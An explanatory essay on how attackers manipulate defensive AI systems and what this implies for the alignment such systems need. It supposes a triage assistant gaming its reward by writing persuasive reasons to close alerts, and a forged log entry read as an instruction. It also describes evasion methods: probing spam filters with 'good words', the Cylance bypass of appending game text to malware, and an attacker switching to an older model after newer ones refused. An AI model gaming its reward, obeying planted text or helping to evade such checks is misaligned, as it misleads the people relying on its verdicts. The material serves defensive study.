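# Adversarial manipulation of defensive AI and what it requires of alignment

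## What defensive AI does and why its alignment requirement is thought to be low

Defensive AI is any AI system used to find, analyse or block hostile action, or to repair its effects. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Mail providers, banks and security companies have run such systems for decades, mostly statistical models that each do one task. More recently they have added large language models, which can read a log file or program code and write an assessment of it in plain English.

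Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principals (the people or organisation it works for) want. Much of the writing on alignment concerns future systems powerful enough to take control away from humanity, and a spam filter is nowhere near that powerful. It is therefore natural to think that a system with a small job needs only a small amount of alignment, and several serious writers hold similar views. Defensive systems are unusual, though, in that much of their input comes from people who want them to make mistakes.

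### The jobs

Mail filtering is the simplest case. The filter scores each incoming message on its text, links and attachments, and the score determines whether the message goes to the inbox, goes to the spam folder or is not delivered at all. For example, a fraudster might write a message that poses as a courier company and asks for a small customs fee through a link. Delivering it would be a miss, which is a hostile input passed as harmless, while binning a real courier's notice would be a false alarm. Both errors occur in every job described below, and a stricter threshold usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

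A malware detector takes in a file, or a record of what a program did when it ran, and returns a verdict. A typical input is a document that looks like an invoice but contains a script that downloads a second program. The attacker writes the file but often builds it around someone else's legitimate software, so most of its contents may be harmless.

A fraud-scoring system uses a payment's amount, shop, time and device, along with the cardholder's history, to score the payment quickly enough for the bank to approve it, decline it or ask for confirmation. If a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a phone from a shop the cardholder has never visited, the thief chooses the shop, the amount and the time of day, but the history comes from the cardholder.

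Large organisations also run many security tools at once, which together raise more alerts than people can review. A triage system ranks these alerts and explains each ranking. For example, if an alert reports a 3 a.m. login from a new country followed by a bulk download of files, the system has to judge whether the cause is a travelling salesperson or a stolen password. Security software writes the alerts, but it copies in file names, commands and subject lines that come from whoever was active on the machine.

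Automatic response systems act on a verdict as well as reaching one. When a laptop starts encrypting hundreds of files as ransomware would, the system disconnects it from the network without waiting for an analyst. This job differs from the others in how much authority the system has, meaning what it may do without a person's approval. The attacker supplies the behaviour that triggers the action.

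Language models have changed the job of finding and patching flaws more than any other defensive job. The model reads program code and reports weaknesses, often with a proposed repair. A classic example is a routine that copies a user's text into a fixed space in memory without checking that it fits; the patch adds the check. Honest developers write most of the code the model reads, though open-source projects accept code from strangers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes AI agents that adapt to unfamiliar systems and discover new routes of attack with little human guidance, whereas older automated tools could only exploit known weaknesses.

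These jobs differ widely in adversarial exposure, the extent to which an attacker can write a system's inputs, shape its training data or observe its responses. A public mail filter is highly exposed because anyone can send it a message and anyone with an account can see what arrived. A tool that looks for flaws in a company's private code is much less exposed.

### Four terms and one triage assistant

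Suppose a company uses an assistant built on a language model to triage alerts. The assistant reads each alert with the surrounding log entries, assigns a priority and writes a two-sentence explanation. Analysts review the alerts in order of priority and rarely get through the whole list.

The assistant's *alignment* depends on what it has learned to pursue. Suppose its training rewarded it whenever it closed an alert and no analyst reopened it. It may then have learned to write persuasive reasons for closing alerts instead of finding intrusions, as the security team wanted. More ability makes such an assistant worse, because its reasons become more persuasive.

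*Reliability* is how often a system performs correctly on the inputs it ordinarily receives. If the team replays 1,000 old alerts with known outcomes and the assistant ranks 990 of them sensibly, it is 99% reliable on alerts of that kind.

*Robustness* is how well a system performs on inputs chosen by someone trying to make it fail. Replaying old alerts reveals very little about robustness, because nobody wrote those alerts with the assistant in mind.

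A robustness claim is only meaningful relative to a *threat model*, which states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. For example, one intruder knows only that a company uses some language model to triage alerts, can choose the file names on a single laptop, and wants the resulting alert to be ranked at the bottom of the list. Another has bought the same product and can test file names at home for a month before attacking the company's network. An assistant that resists the first intruder might still fail against the second.

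An assistant can fail on robustness without seeming to have any alignment problem, as when it is doing its best for the team but believes a forged log entry. The case is less clear when the forged text reads as an instruction and the assistant obeys it, because it is then doing what the intruder wants.

### The task-level alignment argument

The task-level alignment argument holds that an AI only needs to be aligned enough for the job it is given, so a limited job requires only limited alignment. People rely on this argument more often than they write it down. The version below is reconstructed from several writers, none of whom makes the whole argument, and is as strong as their work allows.

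1. Alignment comes in degrees, and how much of it a system needs depends on what people use the system for.
2. A system has enough alignment for a job if it behaves acceptably on the inputs the job in fact brings. Inputs it never meets do not count.
3. A system's abilities and authority put a ceiling on the damage it can do by departing from its principals' wishes.
4. Defensive jobs call for limited abilities and limited authority.
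5. Occasional errors are tolerable, because people and other safeguards catch most of what one system gets wrong.
6. Testing before release shows whether the system behaves acceptably and how often it errs.
7. So a defensive AI needs only limited alignment, and its developers can confirm before release that it has it.

This is a good argument. It explains why people deployed spam filters without waiting for a general theory of alignment, and why they were right to do so.

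Holden Karnofsky comes closest to combining defence with limited systems. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI, roughly AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, within a year. Magma could cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, or it could do nothing while a less careful rival deploys one. Karnofsky's proposed response includes defensive work. Aligned systems could find and patch the security holes that misaligned ones would exploit, and Magma could give companies and governments tools to monitor for dangerous activity.

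He wants Magma's systems to have four properties. The most demanding is value-alignment, which means pursuing the objectives people would want pursued if they fully understood what the system was doing. The other three are honesty, corrigibility (allowing people to alter the system or shut it down) and legibility (reasoning that people can follow). He doubts that any known method clearly produces any of the four, and would have Magma try for all of them. He also suggests that Magma build limited systems that are unlikely to be dangerous. Some would lack awareness of their own situation and work only on narrow problems. Others would pursue only immediate results, or would earn reward for plans that people approve of, regardless of how the plans turn out. He thinks such systems might still be powerful enough to improve cybersecurity.

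That is premise 3 and part of premise 4, not the conclusion. Karnofsky does not find it "super likely" that limited systems would be enough for all of Magma's objectives. He also says the defensive strategy works only if Magma's safe systems and the people around them are at least as powerful in aggregate as the unsafe systems others deploy. That requirement is hard to meet with systems that are safe because they are limited.

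A two-author reply to Karnofsky from the same year states premise 1 almost word for word. It measures how desirable an AI is by how far it helps Magma reach its goals while avoiding bad outcomes, and says this depends on the AI's use, such as improving cybersecurity. It also treats alignment as a matter of degree. Honesty, for example, can range from a system that is never honest to one whose honesty people can verify. The reply adds differential capability (competence at Magma's particular objectives) and robustness (keeping its other good properties in unforeseen situations) to Karnofsky's list. It does not conclude that a cyber defender needs little alignment.

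Their use of "robustness" needs care, because a situation the developers did not foresee is different from a hostile input that someone else devised. Karnofsky's own discussion of robustness concerns a third problem, an AI that behaves well in training and then, once deployed, finds a real opportunity to seize power. He recommends adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalise the behaviour, but the danger he has in mind comes from the AI and not from an outsider who writes its inputs.

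The best-known version of the idea of "enough alignment for the job" is Jan Leike's. *Alignment MVP* (Leike, 2022) proposes building an AI just aligned enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to align more capable successors. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the smallest version of a product worth having.) Such a system would not need to tell people everything it knows, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful, and it would not need to interact with the real world or the open internet. This isolation makes Leike's case much easier, but most defensive jobs don't allow it. A mail filter, for example, has to process messages from the open internet.

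A "sufficiently aligned" system can also be highly capable. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, borrows Leike's term for systems at or above the level of top human experts.

Carlsmith is also the best source for premise 2. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* he calls it "unnecessarily ambitious" to focus on AI that is aligned in some richer sense, such as AI that people would happily give arbitrary power. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he says that an AI's motivations can be quite strange so long as they lead to safe behaviour on any dangerous inputs that the AI "is in fact exposed to", by which he means inputs that give it a chance to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown. He compares such an AI to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many real uses even though people can alter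 a picture so that a classifier mislabels it when no human would.

The comparison is fair for sorting photographs of cats, because nobody gains when one is mislabelled. A malware detector has the same weakness, and many people would profit from exploiting it. Carlsmith's standard still applies to the detector, but it is much harder to meet because attackers can influence which inputs the system is in fact exposed to.

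### How limited is defence?

Premise 4 looks strongest for the mail filter, which can only sort mail. It is weaker for the jobs later in the list. An automatic responder that can lock every account in a company has a lot of authority, and a system that finds unknown flaws has an ability that attackers would pay for. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* acknowledges in its title that defense requires giving AI offensive skills.

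*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* makes the strongest form of this point. It claims that a defensive AI must have at least all the capabilities an offensive AI would need to pose an existential threat, so it could do the same damage with the same resources. If that is right, the most demanding defensive work is not a limited job. But the thesis is about holding off existential threats from misaligned AI indefinitely, and it does not imply that a fraud-detection model must be able to commit fraud.

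Some AI systems may be capable enough to help a great deal with safety work but still unable, given the precautions around them, to disempower humanity. *AI for AI safety*, by Carlsmith, calls this range a "sweet spot", and its examples of safety work include cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue AI activity and blocking manipulation. Carlsmith isn't sure that people will get to use the period when AI is in this range, or for how long. Premise 4 is therefore best judged separately for each job. It is true for most of the defensive AI now in use, doubtful for automatic responders with wide powers, and probably false for the most capable flaw-finding systems.

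### What the argument leaves unstated

Premises 5 and 6 rest on three further assumptions, and attackers bear on all of them.

The first assumption is that deployment resembles testing. Results on the security team's 1,000 old alerts predict next year's performance only if next year's alerts arise in much the same way as last year's. Alignment writers know this problem well, but they usually attribute it to the AI's growing powers. On the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* grants that alignment need not be perfect for things to go very well, but denies that "partially aligned" systems are therefore good enough. It stresses the critical differences between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to recover from. For a triage assistant, deployment can differ from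 testing simply because intruders change their tools.

Premise 5 also requires the assistant's errors to be scattered more or less at random. An intrusion tends to raise several alerts, so if the errors are scattered, at least one alert will probably reach an analyst. But if the errors share a cause, such as the assistant giving low priority to anything that resembles the company's nightly backup, an intrusion that looks like the backup can go unnoticed at every stage. The replay would give the same 99% figure in both cases.

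The third assumption, that nobody is searching for the errors, may also be false. An employee who stumbles into the backup blind spot won't notice, but an intruder who finds it will return to it. Only this assumption is about an adversary, since testing can fail to match deployment, and errors can cluster, without anyone intending harm. But an adversary who searches successfully makes the other two assumptions false as well, because the search changes the inputs the system receives and concentrates them where the system is weak.

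Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses how people might hand decisions over to AI systems, completely or one task at a time. It explicitly sets adversarial manipulation aside, assuming that someone will separately handle other problems "that could make behavioral testing very misleading", such as poisoned data and human adversaries who hijack the AI. This is a reasonable way to divide up a hard subject, but it leaves out the conditions under which a mail filter always operates.

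### Pope's case that training is not an adversary

Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless something changes, has long urged alignment researchers to adopt a "security mindset", the security engineer's habit of asking how a design will break. In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that this habit comes from the wrong field.

Pope argues that computer security is hard because an intelligent opponent studies the defence. A method that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block about 0%, once attackers have adapted to it. Training an AI to have good values usually involves no such opponent. Training can still go wrong, but gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) will not adapt to defeat a technique, so one that produces good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution.

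Pope accepts that a misaligned AI that already exists would be an adversary, and that people facing it would need to think like security engineers. He argues, however, that the mere possibility of such an AI in future does not make today's work on values adversarial. One critic agreed that training itself is neutral, but argued that the training data and objective must be chosen with a security mindset from the start, because a poor choice may produce an AI that works against people. Pope and the critic disagree mainly about how often ordinary choices would produce such an AI.

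Pope's second concession matters more for defensive AI. He accepts that some users will craft inputs to make a deployed model misbehave, and that chatbots of the time failed quickly against clever attempts. He doesn't think this shows that their values are bad, because enough pain or exhaustion could drive almost anyone to act badly, and we don't conclude that everyone is unaligned. He judges a system by whether it steers towards or away from the inputs that would make it misbehave.

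This is a persuasive account of good values, but it offers little reassurance to someone running a triage assistant. The assistant's job is to take in suspicious material, so it would be useless if it steered away from it. Pope treats hostile users as a fraction of the traffic, whereas defensive AI exists because of them.

His distinction allows two readings of the attacker's presence. On the first, it defeats the task-level argument, because a system that outsiders can turn against its principals was never aligned enough for the job, however small the job looked. On the second, the argument still holds for alignment, but the attacker adds a separate requirement, robustness, which even a perfectly aligned system could fail to meet. Which reading is right depends a good deal on what attackers can do to these systems and how often they succeed.

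## How an adversary changes the arithmetic of reliability

A security team can replay old alerts to measure how reliable its triage assistant is, but an intruder only needs to find one input that gets through. An assistant can handle nearly all of the old alerts correctly and still fail on an input that an intruder could send.

### Two losses for one system

Each measure has a standard formula, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out both. In slightly simplified notation, the team's measure is

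Expected loss = E[ ℓ(m(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as an email, and y is the truth about it, hostile or harmless. The pair (x, y) is drawn at random from a distribution D, the ordinary mix of mail. The model m gives a verdict m(x), and the loss ℓ measures how bad that verdict is when the truth is y. In the simplest version, ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the average over pairs drawn from D. With the simple loss, the expected loss is the error rate, which we can estimate by replaying old cases.

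The intruder's measure is

Adversarial loss = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(m(x′), y) ]

N(x) is the set of inputs the attacker could send in place of x, and x′ is any one of them. The maximum is the loss from the most damaging x′. It is inside the average because the attacker chooses x′ after seeing x, as *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) points out. Adversarial loss can never be lower than expected loss, because the attacker can always leave x unchanged.

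Suppose a mail filter receives 1,000 fraudulent messages and misses 10. An attacker could reword another 400 so that they get past the filter and still defraud the recipient. The filter's expected loss on the 1,000 messages is 0.01, and its adversarial loss is 0.41. Harmless mail adds the same amount to both losses, as long as the attacker can't rewrite other people's messages.

Measured reliability depends heavily on what is included in N(x), the set of inputs an attacker can substitute for x. Uesato's group used all inputs within a small fixed distance of x, which is convenient for images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that real attackers rarely face that limit. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the viewers don't mind. A malware author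 can change a file in any way that keeps it working, so for a malware detector N(x) is too large to list.

Testers therefore can't compute the maximum. They can only measure the damage done by a particular attack, which gives a lower bound because a weak attack misses inputs that a better one would find. Uesato and colleagues retested several published defences for image classifiers using stronger attacks. One defence had kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its inventors used, but fell to 0% in the retest. Another fell from 75% to below 10%. This is a problem for the premise that testing before release shows how often a system errs. Unlike a replay, which gives an unbiased estimate of expected loss, an attack test gives only a minimum for adversarial loss.

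### A thousand attempts

Consider a detector with a miss rate p of 0.001, meaning that it passes one hostile input in a thousand. An attacker makes n attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches 50% at 693 attempts and passes 99% before 5,000. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the same calculation to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

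The 63% figure is useful as a warning, but it is a poor forecast because it assumes that the 1,000 attempts are independent. A fixed model will usually classify the same file the same way every time, so sending one file 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. Variants of a single idea also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that variants of one idea in a hundred get through a tenth of the time, and variants of the other ninety-nine never do. The average miss rate is still 0.001, but an intruder who picks one idea at random and sends 1,000 variants of it has only about a 1% chance of success.

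*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a related pattern in data on language models' repeated attempts at problems and on repeated attempts to jailbreak the models. For any single problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. Averaged over many problems of unequal difficulty, it generally fell far more slowly, because the hard problems still had low success rates after many attempts.

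But an intruder who tries each of the hundred ideas ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through if exactly one of them works. An intruder who can see the verdicts will do better, by dropping hopeless ideas and refining those that nearly pass. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, concludes that attackers with enough attempts are likely to evade even highly accurate systems. An input that fools one model will often fool others trained for the same task, so intruders can make some of their attempts against somebody else's system.

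Replay increases the number of misses. If 1,000 attempts are independent, one gets through on average. If the attacker can keep resending whatever first got through, the average rises to about 368, because every attempt after the first success also succeeds. A spammer, who is paid by volume, would care more about that average than about the 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The defender may be able to stop the attacker from trying again. Let p be the miss rate, the chance that an attempt gets through, and let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker permanently shut out. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever getting through is then p / (p + (1 − p)d). If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 9% when d is 1%, and about 1% when d is 10%. At rates like these, doubling the chance of a lockout protects the defender about as well as halving the miss rate.

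Retraining can also end a run of successful attacks. Gilmer and colleagues note that any attack method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender who collects samples can train a new model on them. An attacker who builds each input from the model's responses produces no fixed distribution to train on.

### Why the defender can't just lower the threshold

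Lowering a detector's alarm threshold reduces misses but adds many false alarms, because harmless events vastly outnumber hostile ones.

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 99% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. It would produce about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

This example adapts one from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' theorem:

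P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [ P(I)·P(A|I) + P(¬I)·P(A|¬I) ]

Here, I means that a record belongs to an intrusion, ¬I that it does not, and A that the detector raised an alarm. P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|¬I) is the false alarm rate. In this example P(I) is 0.00002 and P(¬I) is 0.99998, so the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false alarm rate. If that rate is 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with a perfect detection rate. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, the share rises to 66% for a perfect detector and 58% for one that catches 70% of intrusions. Several of the systems whose test results Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high to reach these shares. Detectors have improved since then, but a low base rate still has the same effect.

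Suppose the team in the 10-in-a-million example lowers its threshold, so that misses fall from 1% to 0.1% and false alarms rise from 0.1% to 1%. (The exact trade-off differs between detectors.) For each million events, the team catches an average of 0.09 more attacks and gets 9,000 more false alarms. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, the workload goes from about 21 eight-hour shifts to more than 200. But an attacker can roughly restore the old odds of getting through by making ten times as many attempts. Whether the lower threshold was worthwhile depends on which side can more easily do ten times the work.

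Analysts also stop believing a detector that is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. He thought most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. The task-level argument relies on people to catch most of what one system gets wrong, which they can do only if they still take its alarms seriously. An attacker can make this harder by deliberately setting off false alarms.

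*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead, which can reduce the problem but give a real intruder more time.

### Spam filtering as a game

So far the miss rate has been a fixed property of the detector. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes it depend on how the attacker responds. The paper describes a game in which Classifier learns a rule from labelled messages and Adversary alters its own spam before it arrives, but can't change anyone else's mail.

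Classifier may have to pay to measure a feature of an input, which is nearly free for email but expensive in, say, counter-terrorism. It gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, and it loses far more by discarding a genuine message than by delivering spam. Adversary incurs a cost for each change to a message and gains when the spam gets through. A rational spammer therefore leaves a message alone if disguising it would cost more than delivery is worth. The spammer also has to limit the changes so that the message still works as an advertisement.

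The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, then the standard method for detecting spam. It learns how much more common each word is in spam than in genuine mail, adds up the evidence from all the words in a message, and compares the total with a threshold. Adversary's best reply is the set of changes that takes the least effort to bring the total below the threshold.

One of the two test sets held 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each message delivered and lost one for each word added, so it could add about 20 words to a message before losing more than it gained. When the filter's penalty for discarding genuine mail was ten times its penalty for letting spam through, it missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer could add words and all 481 afterward.

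| What the spammer could do | Misses, ordinary filter | Misses, filter built for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Add words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words priced by their length | 477 | 94 |
| Swap words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter had learned that certain words seldom appear in spam. This was true only while spammers had no reason to use those words, and the filter's reliance on them created one. Dalvi and colleagues distinguish this kind of change, which depends on the classifier, from ordinary drift, in which the data change over time for unrelated reasons.

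An adversary complicates the idea of judging a system only on the inputs it receives in its job, because spammers, for example, would have written different spam for a different filter. Developers can't collect the relevant spam in advance to test a filter, because spammers won't write it until they have that filter to beat.

For each message it receives, the filter built for the game adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as that message. It raised fewer false alarms than the ordinary filter, with none in the word-adding games compared with two. Spammers now rarely sent undisguised spam, so a genuine message that looked like undisguised spam was less suspicious than before.

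The filter achieved these impressive results with big advantages. It moved second, it was built with knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, and the spammer believed it was facing an ordinary filter. The spammer was also assumed to know every detail of that ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, the two sides kept changing their strategies. The filter gave less weight to the spammer's favourite words, the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again. The filter built for the game did better than an ordinary one in every round, but the 93 misses are best read as what a defender can achieve when it has good information and moves last.

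### What an attempt costs now

The spammer's choice between editing a message and leaving it alone is one case of a general rule. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and is worth v when it succeeds, attacking is profitable when p × v is greater than c. If a successful break-in is worth $5,000 and the detector's miss rate is 0.001, the average attempt brings in $5. Against that same detector, an attacker who has to pay a skilled person $500 per attempt will go elsewhere, while one who pays $1 will keep going.

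In 2026 investigators published the costs of real attacks. Several attackers had used AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out long tasks with little supervision. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* describes a campaign discovered by Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge. Starting on 25 September, one operator used fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions to direct agents to attack company websites. They tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per success. The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches*, a rather promotional article, also gives NorForge's estimates of a success rate of around 10% and an average cost of about $5 per task, including failures.

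The security firm Gambit found similar costs in a separate campaign to steal card details from online shops. According to TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* (2026), the operator's own accounts showed a mean cost of $25.46 per target over 101 completed scans, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. Between 10 and 15 September, the AI agents launched 105 waves of attacks and compromised 27 organisations to varying degrees. The operator typed only a few prompts per target. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026) reports that Gambit estimated the whole operation's AI costs at $12,000 to $18,000.

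A third investigation, by TrendAI, found 44 agents that targeted at least 19 organisations in October using a single automated process. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* cautions that such attacks may still need people at some stages.

These prices don't carry over directly to the 1,000-attempt example, because they are per website, and 23 hours of work on one website includes many smaller attempts. The reports also don't measure how well the agents did against defensive AI. And a 10% success rate across 1,200 sites doesn't mean that a second pass would break into another 10%, because the weakest sites were already breached. But patient, repetitive probing used to need a skilled person's time, and in these campaigns it cost a few dollars to a few tens of dollars per target. The agents' high failure rate didn't matter much because, as Hoffman says,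 attackers often need a tool that works once, while a defender needs one that works consistently.

It is less clear how much extra damage the extra attempts have done. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) summarises a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and security companies. Most of them saw 30–100% more attacks in October than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. But Rapid7 counted 41% more attacks with no increase in critical incidents, and Sophos and Huntress saw no change in the number of cases, though Sophos's billable hours rose 23%. Rapid7's figures would make sense if many of the new attempts took little effort and were aimed at targets that withstood them or didn't matter much, but a survey of 16 companies can't establish that.

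### What the defender gets in return

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. The arguments for attackers include "Attackers only need one success". The arguments for defenders include that attackers must penetrate all defences, that attacks take time and that defenders can observe their own networks. He concludes that the subject has too many sides for a single answer about whom AI will help.

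The repeated-attempts formula can also work for the defender. If an intruder has to take ten steps inside a network, and each has an independent 10% chance of being noticed, the defender notices the intrusion 65% of the time. A shared blind spot, like the one for the nightly backup, would lower that figure.

Attempts leave traces. Fagerland found the NorForge campaign by searching the web for exposed copies of Cairn, the software that coordinated the agents, and Gambit recovered the card thief's staging server. In both cases the traces were on the attackers' own machines, and discovery did not quickly end the attacks. Fagerland identified the activity from around 2 October, but *Hackerul care a spart peste 100 de site-uri cu AI* (2026) reports that the campaign kept adding targets until the middle of the month. The card thefts had been going on since at least July and were still under way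 when Gambit published on 22 September. These attackers faced a low d in the earlier formula.

Attackers also face limits. The card thief used an older Anthropic model after newer ones refused the requests. When one American company tried to pay a ransom, the hackers told it to wait because they were too busy, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. Agents had reduced the work of breaking in, but apparently people still had to collect the ransoms.

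Rate limits increase the time an attacker needs to make a given number of attempts. At one attempt per second, 693 attempts take under 12 minutes. At ten a day, they take about ten weeks, during which the defender may notice the pattern or update the model. A bank can impose such a limit by counting declined payments on each card. Limiting attempts is harder for a public mail filter, because strangers can legitimately send mail and an attacker with 100 accounts gets 100 times the allowance. An attacker who has bought a copy of the detector can test inputs on it privately, so the defender can neither see the failed attempts nor limit them.

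## Probing a detector until something gets through

Evasion means altering a hostile input so that a trained detector lets it through. How hard this is depends on what the attacker can see and change. An attacker who can see the detector's verdicts can use each failure to choose the next attempt, and much evasion works this way.

### What a verdict gives away

Many detectors work like the naive Bayes spam filter, by comparing a total of weighted evidence with a threshold. The total is

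score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the input. For example, x might be 1 if a message contains the word "meeting" and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is that feature's weight, which is negative if the feature is more common in genuine mail than in spam. The starting value w₀ reflects how common spam is overall. A spammer who doesn't want to remove anything from the message has to add features with negative weights.

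The spammer can't see the weights but can often see verdicts. Adding one word to a message far above the threshold doesn't change the verdict. If the message is only just above the threshold, one helpful word gets it through, and the spammer learns that the word's weight is negative. So the spammer first needs a message close to the threshold, and then learns something about one more word from almost every test.

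Attackers who have the model can skip the tests and compute its gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. They can then alter the features that affect the score most. A numerical score gives less information than a gradient but more than a bare verdict, because it shows how much each change helped. Some attackers get no feedback, for example when a platform removes spam hours later without telling the sender.

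### Good words in spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much such testing helps a spammer. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights purely to separate spam from genuine mail. They set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of genuine mail, a high figure that they attribute partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then estimated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

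| What the spammer does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text, without testing | 112 | 149 |
| Tests until enough helpful words turn up | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262 test messages) |
| Keeps testing to find the most helpful words | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987 test messages) |

The best guesses were words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their mail with them.

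On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer misses than naive Bayes. But it was far easier to fool by testing, because it gave a few words very large weights and a spammer who found them needed only nine of them. A company that chose between the two by replaying old mail would have picked the less robust filter.

Sending nearly 69,000 test messages may be practical for a large-scale spammer. Lowd and Meek think even 100,000 would be reasonable for a spammer trying to deliver ten million messages, whereas 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. They also considered having the filter give deliberately inconsistent answers, but a spammer can repeat each test and average the results, and the inconsistency causes the filter to make more mistakes on real mail.

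Retraining worked much better. In a second experiment, the spammer could add up to 100 words to each message from a list of 1,000 found by testing. The amount of spam blocked fell by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on examples of the altered spam, and both blocked about as much as before the attack. However, the retrained filters were tested against the same word lists used to make their new training examples. A real spammer could start testing again, so the defence depends on retraining faster than spammers find new words. Lowd and Meek assume, and hope, that this is possible.

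### The Cylance bypass

Detectors more complex than a filter that counts words can also be fooled. Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product, used a neural network with thousands of features to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a small security firm, showed how to get most malware past it (*Cylance, I Kill You!*, 2019).

Cylance shipped the model with its product, so the researchers could score any file privately, as often as they liked. Scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. The product also kept a short list of programs that it allowed regardless of the main model's score. The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of these programs, but they soon gave up because the product compared files with the listed programs using thousands of features, some of which were extremely hard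 to change.

They found an easier bypass in the main model. Many of its roughly 7,000 features depended only on the text in a file. One program on the exceptions list was a popular online game, and when the researchers added text from it to a malicious file, the score jumped from strongly malicious to almost perfectly harmless. Skylight reports that the same text worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 88.54% of a larger set of 384 malicious files. The researchers suspected, but didn't establish, that Cylance had retrained the model to stop it from blocking the game and had left it with a strong bias towards anything containing the game's text.

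CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. It adds that the attack would take little effort at either rate, because the attacker doesn't have to rewrite the malware.

Cylance released a fix within three days. The fix added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, then asked the testing company SE Labs to attack the new version using the researchers' technique and others. The new version caught every altered file, though BlackBerry doesn't say how many there were. In September, Skylight found that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

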